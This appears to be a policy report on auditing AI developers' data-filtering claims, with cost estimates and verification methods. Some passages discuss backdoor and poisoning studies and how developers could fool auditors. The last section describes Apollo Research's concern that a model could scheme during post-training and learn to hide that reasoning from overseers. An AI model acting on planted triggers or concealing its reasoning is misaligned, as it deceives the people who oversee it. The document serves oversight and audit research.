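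The comparison is suggestive, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily. All 250 poisoned documents taught the same simple response to a phrase, and nothing else in the corpus contradicted it. A virus manual contains many facts, and a model may need several sources to learn each one. Anthropic itself warns that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, and the team didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training.

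### Side effects can reverse with size

Small runs can also be misleading about developers' claims that their filters do no harm. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied developers' filters for discarding low-quality web pages. They trained models from 15 million to 7 billion parameters repeatedly on the same samples of web text. In their main comparison, the smallest model did better with most of the filters than without them, however long it trained. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than with any of the five filters. The larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

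These filters are designed to remove low-quality text rather than dangerous text, and the advantage appeared only after a lot of computing on a limited supply of text. Still, large models evidently learn from text that is useless to small ones. Filtering out text about viruses might therefore reduce a frontier model's knowledge of ordinary biology, even if it has no such effect on a small model.

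*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports a reversal over a much smaller range of model sizes. Training on educational web pages instead of a broader selection raised a 240-million-parameter model's accuracy by 5.0 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.4 points. The effect on science questions was similar at both sizes, at 2.1 and 2.5 points. A university that tested only the smaller model could not have known that its science result would hold at the larger size and the other would reverse.

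### Differences other than size

Even outsiders who could afford to train a model as large as Larch's wouldn't have Larch's recipe. König and colleagues define the effect of a change for one particular recipe, so an experiment with another recipe estimates a different quantity, which may or may not be close. They cite several teams who found that scaling laws for model and dataset size held only while the mixture of training data stayed the same. Companies often keep that mixture secret, even when they release the weights. For a virus filter, the mixture determines how much related biology the model still learns, and therefore how much it can draw on to infer what the filter removed.

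The length of training also matters. Scaling studies usually stop at about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often train for much longer so they can sell a smaller model that costs less to run. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80 tokens per parameter. Maiwald and colleagues found that their filter's effect on viral proteins was still growing when they stopped training, after less than a third of the steps used for the original protein models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the effect of corrupted text on a 774-million-parameter model also drifted during training.

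Developers increasingly have language models rewrite web pages or generate new text for training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested how rewriting affects planted text. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning. The 250-document attack might therefore fail against a developer that rewrites its web data, whatever the size of the model. For filtering, the bigger concern is that meaning can survive rewriting. If Larch rewrites its pages before filtering them, a dangerous passage could keep its content but lose the words on the blocklist.

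Post-training can change how results vary with model size. Graf and colleagues trained models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with planted comments favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. After pretraining, the bias was about equally strong at every size. After the same fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and safety examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Testing only the pretrained models would have missed this difference.

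That experiment concerned a preference, which may be easier to train away than it is to teach a model new knowledge. But frontier developers now follow pretraining with weeks of reinforcement learning, while the public filtering studies stopped at pretraining or added fairly light fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether later training would reinforce or erode the separation they created. A model that practises thousands of biology problems with a search tool might recover much of the knowledge a filter removed. OpenAI's fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss improved under that kind of training, but OpenAI had no unfiltered version to compare it with.

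### What a small run says about a developer's claim

Three studies, using quite different kinds of data, found that filtering had a greater effect on the removed subject as models got larger, and none found the effect shrinking below 5 billion parameters. If Larch says that its filter removed virology from a model of 10 billion parameters, a good outside experiment at 5 billion makes that believable, provided that the two filters and corpora are similar. The same experiment is weak support for a claim about a model a hundred times larger, because small models can't show the processes most likely to reverse the trend.

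Negative results call for even more caution. An outside group may find no effect only because its models were too small, as the smaller protein models were for predicting mutations. A finding that the filter did no harm is the least likely to transfer to frontier models, because side effects can change sign between 240 million and one billion parameters.

Runs at several sizes are much more useful than one run at the largest size a group can afford. They can show that researchers have been measuring the wrong quantity, as they did in the poisoning study, and they produce testable predictions. The university in the invented example could publish both of its curves and ask Larch to train one matched pair at 32 billion parameters, using Larch's data. A gap near 18 points would favour curve A, and one near 12 would favour curve B. The university would need its own small runs to know which experiment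 to request, but only Larch could run that experiment with Larch's recipe.

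## Is it cheaper and better for developers to run the experiments?

A university that has tested a virus filter on small models may still need Larch to train a larger pair with Larch's own data and recipe. Some people would go further and leave all such experiments to developers.

Developers have a strong case for running the experiments themselves. Larch has already collected its corpus, debugged its training code, contracted for computing capacity and hired people who know why training runs crash. It has often already trained one of the two models in the matched pair, because the model it sells is the filtered version. An outside group has to buy or build all of this, and it can still test only an approximation of Larch's filter, data and post-training.

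### What a training run costs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Two of them go into predicting the token and the other four into working out how to adjust the weights. For N parameters and D tokens, the number of operations is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those. The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which gives

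C ≈ 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in this kind of training. If it does 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice, the run takes about 15,800 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, the run costs about $32,000.

O'Brien and colleagues reported 15,632 processor-hours, which is almost the same. Their runs needed about 8.3 operations per parameter per token, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. But their processors ran faster, at 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the two differences cancel out. With 128 processors, a run took about five days.

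Two dollars an hour was too low by late 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which tracks rental prices across the market, listed an H100 at $2.82 in mid-November. A month earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53. Longer contracts cost less, but their prices had risen too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It also reported that GPUs for short-term rental had sold out, so a university with a grant might not have found any to rent.

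The table gives the cost of training one model. A matched pair costs twice as much unless one of the models already exists.

| Run | Operations | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.82 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,800 | $32,000 | $45,000 |
| 32 billion parameters, 20 tokens each | 1.2 × 10²³ | 85,000 | $170,000 | $240,000 |
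| 512 billion parameters, 20 tokens each | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 22 million | $44 million | $62 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million | $200 million |

The last run costs about 4,400 times as much as the first. The university in the earlier example needed a 32-billion-parameter model to decide between its two curves.

None of these figures includes failed runs, trial runs or salaries. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000. They released four models saved after the main 500 billion tokens and eight that continued through the final 50 billion. Training these models took 2.4 trillion tokens in total, or about 68,000 processor-hours. At $3.34 an hour, SemiAnalysis's figure for the second quarter of 2025, that would cost about $230,000, just under half the value of the contract. Trial runs, idle processors and the hardware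 problems the researchers mention may account for the rest, but the researchers may also not have used the whole contract. The contract didn't cover the computing for the filters or the attacks.

Staff can easily cost more than computing at this size. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, three cost $300,000 for six months.

Repeating runs is expensive too. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the average difference over n matched pairs of runs has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). If σ is 1 point, reducing the standard deviation of the average difference to half a point takes eight pairs, or 16 runs. Sixteen runs the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $700,000.

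Even if failures and staff doubled the bill, a pair at 32 billion parameters would cost about $1 million. A government institute or a large foundation could pay that. Very few outsiders could pay for a pair at 512 billion parameters, which would cost more than $120 million before any failures. Developers therefore have a decisive cost advantage at frontier size, but at smaller sizes it matters more that they have the right data and recipe.

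### How much computing frontier models use

AI safety laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for frontier models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's recent models had used fewer, and many considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, also said on X that most had used fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by the forum user backslashN, links to a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes post-training.

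The statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, but it doesn't identify them. Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. In his own estimates, he assumes about 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them.

An older figure is consistent with the statement. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted that Anthropic had put the cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars and had said the training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

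Kaplan's explanation, according to 机器之心, is that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run, although it would still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If so, a second full-size model for a matched pair would often cost less than $200 million. That's a lot of money for a test, but much less than you might expect from a developer's total spending on computing.

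Developers also have enough computing capacity to run the experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had at most the equivalent of just under 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. Cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but a developer with access to the equivalent of a million H100s could easily spare enough for a small experiment. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about three days of its total capacity, and a run the size of *Deep Ignorance* would take about one minute.

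Using all of a developer's processors for three days is still a large commitment when processors are scarce, because the developer has to postpone a product or other research. Few developers are likely to volunteer to train a second full-size model. They are more likely to offer a smaller pair of models, or to look for ways to avoid training the second model from scratch.

### Ways to make a matched run cheaper

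Two models that differ only in the last part of their training can share the rest. Larch could train one model for 90% of the planned tokens, copy the checkpoint, and finish one copy on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The second model would cost a tenth of a full run. O'Brien and colleagues saved money this way, training eight models with 2.4 trillion tokens instead of the 4.4 trillion that separate runs would have taken.

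Branching suits measures that work late in training, such as the stories about well-behaved AI. It can't show what a filter does when Larch applies it from the beginning, because both copies have already learned virology in the first 90% of training.

Filtering only the late data might still help, because developers often save their best scientific text for the end. In *Deep Ignorance*, academic papers and Wikipedia made up 30% of the final stage. But none of the released models was filtered in that stage alone, so we can't tell from them how well this would work. The paper also tested all four combinations of a stronger and a weaker filter in the two stages. The average score on its two strict tests of hazardous knowledge fell from 39.7% without filtering to between 29.9% and 31.0%. With only one run per combination, the four results are too close to show which is best.

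Larch can also reuse the small models it trains to test changes to its recipe. If it already has an unfiltered model at each size, it only needs to train the filtered ones. Outsiders can reuse a developer's models in the same way when the developer publishes everything. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) followed the public recipe for OLMo 2's smallest model closely enough to use the official version as their comparison, so they trained one model instead of two.

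They then put ten experiments into that one run. They changed 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens, adding invented facts for one experiment, reasoning problems for another and poisoned text for a third. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five got similar results. The main danger is that one experiment could affect another. Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a way to test for this beforehand by continuing to train an existing checkpoint, and found negligible interactions. Their largest model had only 2.7 billion parameters.

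Developers could use the same idea to test filters. Suppose Larch trains one model without virology and another without nuclear physics. Each model can serve as the unfiltered comparison for the subject missing from the other, so Larch can test two filters with two runs instead of three. The subjects would have to overlap very little, so virology and immunology would be a poor choice.

Larch could also let outsiders add material to a run it already planned. They might write documents about growing an imaginary virus and mix them into the raw data before Larch filters it. If the finished model can correctly answer questions about the virus, the filter missed some of the documents. A few pages probably wouldn't be enough for this test to work. Bordt and Pawelczyk used 26 million tokens in their experiment with invented facts, and their model still answered only 25% of the questions correctly.

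### Cheap experiments are easy to select

These savings make it easier for Larch to run the experiment, but they don't give outsiders a reason to believe the result, and in one way they make it harder to believe.

Suppose Larch's filter does nothing, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If Larch trains one pair, there is about a 2% chance that the filtered model will score at least 2.8 points lower by luck. If Larch trains 20 pairs and publishes only the best-looking one, the chance is

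1 − 0.977²⁰ ≈ 0.37

Even if the filter did nothing, the published result would show an average fall of about 2.6 points. At the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, the 20 pairs would cost about $1.8 million and take a developer roughly 40 minutes using a million H100s. An outside group that can afford only one pair couldn't choose among results this way.

An auditor who inspected the published pair would find nothing wrong, because Larch trained the two models as described and their scores differ by 2.6 points. The auditor also needs to know about the other 19 pairs.

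Developers can select favorable results without being dishonest. Researchers stop runs that look unpromising and search harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. They also choose a model size and training length, and these choices can determine the result, as model size did in the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues. A developer that wanted to show its filter was harmless could honestly report results from small models. A company may also not publish its results, as seems to have happened with whatever experiments led Anthropic to decide against filtering.

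University researchers also have reasons to prefer striking results, so outside experiments can be selectively reported too. But groups with different funders and different views of filtering are unlikely to leave out the same findings. O'Brien and colleagues, who favoured filtering, published their failed attempt to use false information to improve on it.

A complete record of a developer's training runs would reveal selective reporting. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on their processors, including who ran it, the model, the data and the processor-hours. The log is meant to verify whether a company has moved computing away from making its models more capable, but it would also list Larch's 19 unpublished pairs.

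The log would have to be far more accurate for this purpose, however. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. For a developer with a million H100s, 6% of a year's capacity is more than 500 million processor-hours. If the error consisted of jobs missing from the log, it could hide over 30,000 runs the size of *Deep Ignorance*. A log good enough to verify a slowdown could therefore miss every filtering experiment the company ran. It would still help with honest developers, who may leave disappointing runs out of a publication but have no reason to falsify their records.

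### Letting outsiders design the run

In a commissioned run, the outsiders choose the size of the models, the filter's threshold, the text that replaces the removed documents, the number of pairs and the tests before Larch starts training. They leave a dated copy of the plan with someone neither side controls. Larch trains the models on its own corpus and lets the outsiders test them with questions Larch hasn't seen. The outsiders can also fine-tune both models to compare how quickly they learn the missing subject. Larch agrees in advance to let them publish whatever they find, except details that would help someone make a weapon.

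The pair of 32-billion-parameter models that the university requested would work well as a commissioned run. The university's two curves predict gaps 5.6 points apart at that size, so with the same noise between runs, a single pair would fit the wrong curve better only about 2% of the time. The pair would cost about $480,000 at November's price, or half that if Larch already had one of the models. Larch might have good reasons to refuse, such as protecting its recipe, but a company that trains frontier models should be able to afford the test.

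The poisoning study by Souly and colleagues came close to this arrangement, although an Anthropic researcher designed the largest runs. *Deep Ignorance* is another precedent. It released checkpoints from before the final stage along with the finished models, and anyone can download a checkpoint and train it through a different final stage for about $4,000. Larch could release a small pair trained on its own corpus in the same way. It might not want to release a large pair, since the unfiltered model would have the knowledge that the filter is meant to remove. Outsiders would then have to test the unfiltered model on Larch's servers.

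Developers could instead give outsiders computing time, which may be more useful than money when rental processors have sold out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) notes that frontier developers already offer credits for safety research, but these pay for using a finished model, which doesn't help anyone who wants to pretrain one. The paper's definition of independence rules out undue influence from whoever supplies the computing as well as from the developer under test. Researchers with a grant from Larch could meet that definition if they were free to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them, but it would be harder if they needed Larch to renew the grant every year.

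To design a sensible experiment, outsiders also need to know a lot about Larch's data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes an experimental level of access that would probably be enough. Evaluators would get a detailed breakdown of the datasets, an account of how the company prepared them, its filter thresholds, and more than 20 working days for their tests. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data or even basic documentation of how a company trained its model.

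Larch could still rehearse a commissioned run. After the university proposes a design, Larch could secretly train the pair and accept the proposal only if it likes the result. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this, and cheaper runs are easier to rehearse. The university could instead propose ten designs and, once Larch accepts them all, pick one at random to run. Larch could still rehearse all ten, but it would have to reject the whole set to avoid an unwelcome result, and the university could publish the refusal.

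Larch could also hand over the wrong models. It might use unlearning on the filtered model to lower its score further, or train the unfiltered one on extra virology to widen the gap. Fine-tuning might expose the unlearning, but the extra virology would be harder to detect from the models alone. An outside evaluator working inside Larch could watch the training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk teams.

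Even an honest commissioned run tests only the models in the experiment. If the pair at 32 billion parameters shows a gap of 18 points, the university has good evidence that Larch's filter works on Larch's data, but not that Larch used the filter properly on the model it sells. To check that, somebody has to examine the records of the run that produced that model.

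## Can an auditor check the claims from data, logs and checkpoints?

Larch says it filtered dangerous virology out of the training text for the model it sells. A commissioned run can't show whether it did, so suppose Larch gives an auditor access to its data, logs and checkpoints. The auditor wants to know whether the filter ran on every document, how many dangerous documents it missed, and whether Larch trained this model on the filtered corpus and nothing else. The auditor can do much of the work of checking the filter with ordinary bookkeeping, but ruling out other training text is much harder.

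### Checking that the filter ran

The auditor needs the raw corpus, the filtered corpus, the removed documents and the filter, including its classifier and threshold. The auditor also needs the filtering job's log, which lists the files that went in and came out, and the data loader's log, which lists the files the training program actually read.

Larch started with 20 billion documents, 200,000 of them virus manuals. Its filter removed 190,000 manuals and about 200 million harmless documents, so the filtered corpus should contain about 19.8 billion. If the data loader read 3 million more documents than that, some text reached the model without passing through the filter.

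Suppose a filtering job crashed on 3 million journal articles and passed them through untouched. An auditor could detect this from a breakdown by source, but not from the totals, because the same number of articles went in and came out. The filter removes about 1% of ordinary text, so if it removed none of the 3 million articles, it almost certainly never scored them. The auditor could also rerun the filter on 100,000 random documents and compare the results with Larch's log, but that would probably miss the fault, because the sample would contain only about 15 of the articles and the filter would normally remove about 1% of those.

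### Why a random sample can't show that the corpus is clean

The obvious way to look for manuals that the filter missed is to draw documents at random and read them. If a share p of the corpus is dangerous, the chance that n random documents are all harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np is about 3. An auditor who reads 300,000 documents and finds nothing dangerous can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a corpus of 10 billion documents could still contain 100,000 dangerous ones. Larch's corpus is about twice as big, so it could contain up to about 200,000, which is how many manuals it had before filtering. The auditor therefore couldn't rule out that Larch never switched the filter on, even after two and a half working years of reading at a minute per document.

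A computer can check a much larger sample but will probably still miss very rare documents. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A random sample of one million documents from a corpus of 10 billion has only a 2.5% chance of including any of them.

The auditor therefore has to scan the whole corpus, and this is cheap compared with training. Running a classifier takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six. If the classifier has m parameters, the model has N and both process the same text, the scan costs

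2m / 6N = m / 3N

of what training cost. Suppose Larch's model has 100 billion parameters and its documents average 1,000 tokens, so the corpus has about 20 trillion. A scan with a one-billion-parameter classifier would then take 1/300 of the training computation. At November's price of $2.82 per processor-hour, that comes to about $78,000, compared with $23.5 million for training.

The scan will still produce far too many false alarms for anyone to read. If the classifier flags one harmless document in a thousand, it will flag nearly 20 million of them. The auditor can have a much larger model check the flagged documents for about $8,000 more. If that model clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 200,000 false alarms will remain along with the manuals. Experts can then read a random thousand of these documents and estimate how many of the rest are dangerous. Sampling works at this stage because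 dangerous documents make up a much larger share of this set than of the original data.

The auditor can't use Larch's classifier for the scan, because every document left in the corpus has already passed it. An independent classifier may miss the same manuals, such as those in other languages. The scan therefore gives only a minimum count, and the auditor needs another way to estimate how many manuals it missed.

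### Planting documents that the filter should catch

Before Larch runs its filter, the auditor could hide 1,000 test documents in the raw corpus and check afterwards how many remain. If 50 do, the filter misses about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3.8% to 6.5%. The filter removed 190,000 real manuals, so it probably missed between 7,500 and 13,000 others.

Planted documents also show whether every source went through the filter. The auditor could put 100 in each of ten sources. If the filter works normally, about five in each will survive. If all 100 in the journals survive, Larch probably never filtered the journals.

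Larch's engineers must not know which documents the auditor planted. The auditor can leave a sealed list with a third party, then give the list to Larch after the check so that Larch can delete any planted documents still in the corpus before training. This check takes far less text than testing whether the finished model has learned about an imaginary virus, because the auditor only has to search the filtered corpus for the planted documents.

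The estimate depends on how realistic the test documents are. Chen and colleagues found that the classifiers that did best on their synthetic documents did not produce the best filter for real data. The auditor could make more realistic tests by translating, rescanning or paraphrasing manuals that Larch has already removed. These tests would favour the filter because it caught the originals, so the auditor should also include manuals from other sources.

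All this requires the auditor to arrive before the filter runs. After Larch has trained the model, the auditor can still measure the miss rate by running the saved filter on new test documents, but this can't show whether the journals went through the filter.

### Was this the corpus that Larch used?

So far the auditor has relied on files that Larch supplied. Larch could have filtered a corpus perfectly, shown it to the auditor, and then trained the model on the unfiltered text.

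A cryptographic commitment makes it harder for Larch to change its account later. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Larch hashes every document, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint remains for the whole corpus, which it publishes before training starts. Later, it can prove that a particular document belongs to the committed corpus by supplying about 35 fingerprints, one for each round of pairing. It can also publish a fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it. But Larch could still commit to one corpus and train on another.

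Re-running the whole of training would settle the matter, but the auditor would need as much computing as Larch. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed checking parts of it instead. They call any method for showing which data produced a model a Proof-of-Training-Data. In theirs, the developer hands over the training data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, trains on the data that supposedly came next, and compares the result with the later one. If Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the two checkpoints and Ŵᵢ is the auditor's result, the error is

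‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. A small error suggests that Larch did train on that data.

The number of segments the auditor has to check depends on how widely Larch cheated. If Larch altered 1% of them, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered segment. If it altered 0.01%, the chance is only 3%. If the run has 10,000 segments, re-running 300 takes 3% of the training computation and costs about $700,000. The auditor would almost certainly notice if Larch had used a quite different corpus throughout, but would probably miss one segment of unfiltered journals.

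Saving 10,000 checkpoints is a burden too, since each would take about 1.4 terabytes if Larch stores 14 bytes per parameter, including what it needs to resume training. Choi and colleagues suggest saving fewer. The auditor would then ask Larch to retrain a long segment on Larch's own machines, saving checkpoints closer together, and would check a short stretch of that segment. This also helps an auditor who doesn't have the same kind of processors as Larch.

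### Cheaper tests and forged histories

Choi and colleagues also found a test that doesn't require any retraining. Just after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document unusually well, and the advantage then fades. They measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on document d

for a checkpoint W. If Larch trained on a document when it said it did, M should jump at the next checkpoint. Checking 1% of the documents in every segment costs about 1.3% of training, or about $300,000 for Larch's model. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the test exposed checkpoints that the researchers had invented by averaging real ones. It also revealed when they had secretly left out as little as 5% of a segment's data.

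That is less useful for checking a filter, because the worry is that Larch trained on extra text. The researchers added 5% of undisclosed computer code to one segment, or 50% more ordinary web text. The memorisation test missed both, since an auditor can't test a document without knowing that it exists. But the weights moved unusually far during the altered segment, and re-running it confirmed the difference. Choi and colleagues warn, however, that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. A developer could also hide the unusual movement by leaving out some declared documents to make room for secret ones.

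The removed manuals make up only about 0.001% of Larch's raw documents. Putting them back would change the weights far less than the additions in those experiments did, and the auditor might well mistake the difference for hardware noise. But Larch has handed over the removed documents, which Choi and colleagues didn't assume an auditor would have, so the auditor knows what Larch would most likely have added. If M jumps at some checkpoint for a large group of removed manuals, relative to similar manuals Larch never had, the removed manuals probably went into training. This should be much easier than running membership tests on finished models, because checkpoints let the auditor look right after the model trains on the manuals, before the effect fades. Nobody seems to have tested this on a commercial filter, and Larch could still have added manuals from somewhere else.

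Larch could also have trained on the manuals before the recorded history begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, considers a developer that first trains on its own private dataset and then on the trust's. Every later checkpoint would pass a retraining test. Choi and colleagues prevent this by having the dataset determine the model's starting weights. The developer computes

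s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is the hash function, ∘ joins the fingerprints together, the d's are the documents, and r is a number the developer chooses so that it can run more than one experiment. A public random-number generator then turns s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. If Larch later deletes one manual from its declared dataset, s changes completely, and neither the starting weights nor the order fits the checkpoints. Larch has to adopt the scheme before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

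A more basic problem is that two kinds of processor can produce slightly different weights from the same data in the same order, because they round numbers differently and the errors build up. The auditor therefore has to accept small mismatches, and a dishonest developer can hide a small change among them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes that the developer record extra information during training so that the auditor can cancel these differences. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead reproduces the arithmetic of graphics processors on an ordinary processor. If auditors could match Larch's weights exactly, re-running a segment of training would reveal even one undisclosed document in it, but they would still have to pick the right segment.

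### Searching a corpus without seeing it

Larch may refuse to give an auditor its entire corpus, which is one of its most valuable assets and may contain private or copyrighted text. EleutherAI and the software group OpenMined tested a way for an outsider to search a private training set without reading it.

The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents. After testing a search program on the mock data, the evaluator sent the program to the data's owner, who could review the code and ask for changes. The owner then ran the program on the real data and returned the results. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the evaluator could use almost any program written in Python.

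The demonstration covered just over 200,000 documents, including a set from the UK AI Security Institute with many references to the chosen targets. The evaluator searched for documents about three fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens, using a method that ranks documents by how distinctive their words are. For the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the search found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of what it returned was relevant. It found 57% of the documents about influenza and 60% of those about RSV, a respiratory virus, but nearly nine in ten of the documents it returned for RSV were irrelevant. A search that misses 40% of relevant documents would overlook 4,000 of the 10,000 manuals in Larch's corpus.

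EleutherAI and OpenMined chose a simple search because they wanted to test the procedure. An auditor could send a good classifier the same way. A bigger weakness is that the data owner runs the program and checks the results before releasing them. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 flagged documents and gave the evaluator only a summary. If Larch did the same, it could run the search on a cleaner dataset or remove unfavorable results. The two groups left that problem for future work.

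The auditor could catch careless cheating by planting documents in the corpus. If the corpus should still contain some of them but Larch returns a clean result, Larch has searched the wrong data or altered the answer. Larch would receive the search program and must not be able to tell from it which documents the auditor planted, so the program couldn't simply list their fingerprints.

### Proofs and sealed machines

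A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need to trust Larch. It lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers they used. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography in AI, describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on the data, such as the number of documents that a classifier flags, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct.

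That would cover most of the audit of Larch's filter, but it takes a huge amount of computing. Early systems handled simple models such as decision trees. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports figures for one system, VeriML, on a small model that reads handwritten digits. The ordinary calculation took 1.5 seconds and the proof took 16.7. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, so an auditor with the data would have saved very little time over repeating the calculation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* compares its method's overhead with that of proving one training step of VGG-11, an image model with 10 million parameters, one ten-thousandth as many as Larch's model has.

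*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) made proofs of language model training more manageable by covering only a low-compute form of fine-tuning, in which the developer freezes the model and trains a small add-on. Each step of 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds to prove in the smaller of two settings, and a laptop could check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. At 17 seconds a step, proving training on 20 trillion tokens would take one machine more than 5,000 years. Pretraining would be slower still because it changes all the weights, which would make the proof about ten times larger by the paper's estimate.

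The October 2026 paper *zkLLMPoT* covers 14 model designs from four families of language model, including Llama and Qwen2.5. But the researchers timed individual operations on artificial numbers, using one 512-token sequence at a time, and added up the times to estimate the total time for each model. None of these papers reports a proof of a complete pretraining run for a large language model, so auditors can't expect one from Larch for now.

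Sealed machines are closer to practical use. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The auditor holds only fingerprints of the data and checkpoints. Larch loads the real files, and the cluster checks that they match the fingerprints, re-runs the chosen segments and reports whether they pass. This lets the auditor rely on the test without seeing the files or leaving Larch in control of it. A zero-knowledge proof could handle one small part of the check by showing that two sets of weights are close without revealing either.

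The same cluster could run the auditor's classifier over the corpus, which would fix the weakness in the EleutherAI demonstration. The scan in this example would take about 28,000 processor-hours, or a little over four days on 256 processors, so the cluster needn't be enormous. Both sides would still have to agree that nobody had tampered with it. But the paper only describes a design, and the auditor would have to persuade Larch to use such a cluster.

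### Text that arrives after pretraining

Even if the auditor proves that Larch pretrained on the filtered corpus, the model that customers use has also been post-trained. That post-training might have included thousands of biology problems, and some of the solutions might contain what the filter removed. Customers could then get the dangerous knowledge from the model even though the claim about pretraining was true.

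Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the text during training and the developer can't commit to it in advance. Auditors would have to inspect that stage in other ways. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has proposed training-run assessments. These cover only post-training and are mainly meant to detect scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals. Apollo thinks there is a better than even chance that signs of scheming would appear during post-training and then become much harder to detect in the finished model.

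Apollo proposes that outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the data and the model's practice attempts, or review the developer's decisions. The reviews would show what went wrong during training and how the developer responded. Apollo worries that a developer could see disturbing reasoning, train the model on nicer-looking examples, and repeat this until such reasoning disappears. Each fix might be sensible, but together they could teach the model to hide the problem.

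Much of this could help with a pretraining audit. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a sentence, such as a detail of an algorithm. Larch can protect its corpus by having the auditor work on Larch's machines and limiting how much data leaves them. Those measures won't protect its filter threshold or data mixture proportions, which an auditor can remember, so Larch would have to rely on a confidentiality agreement for those.

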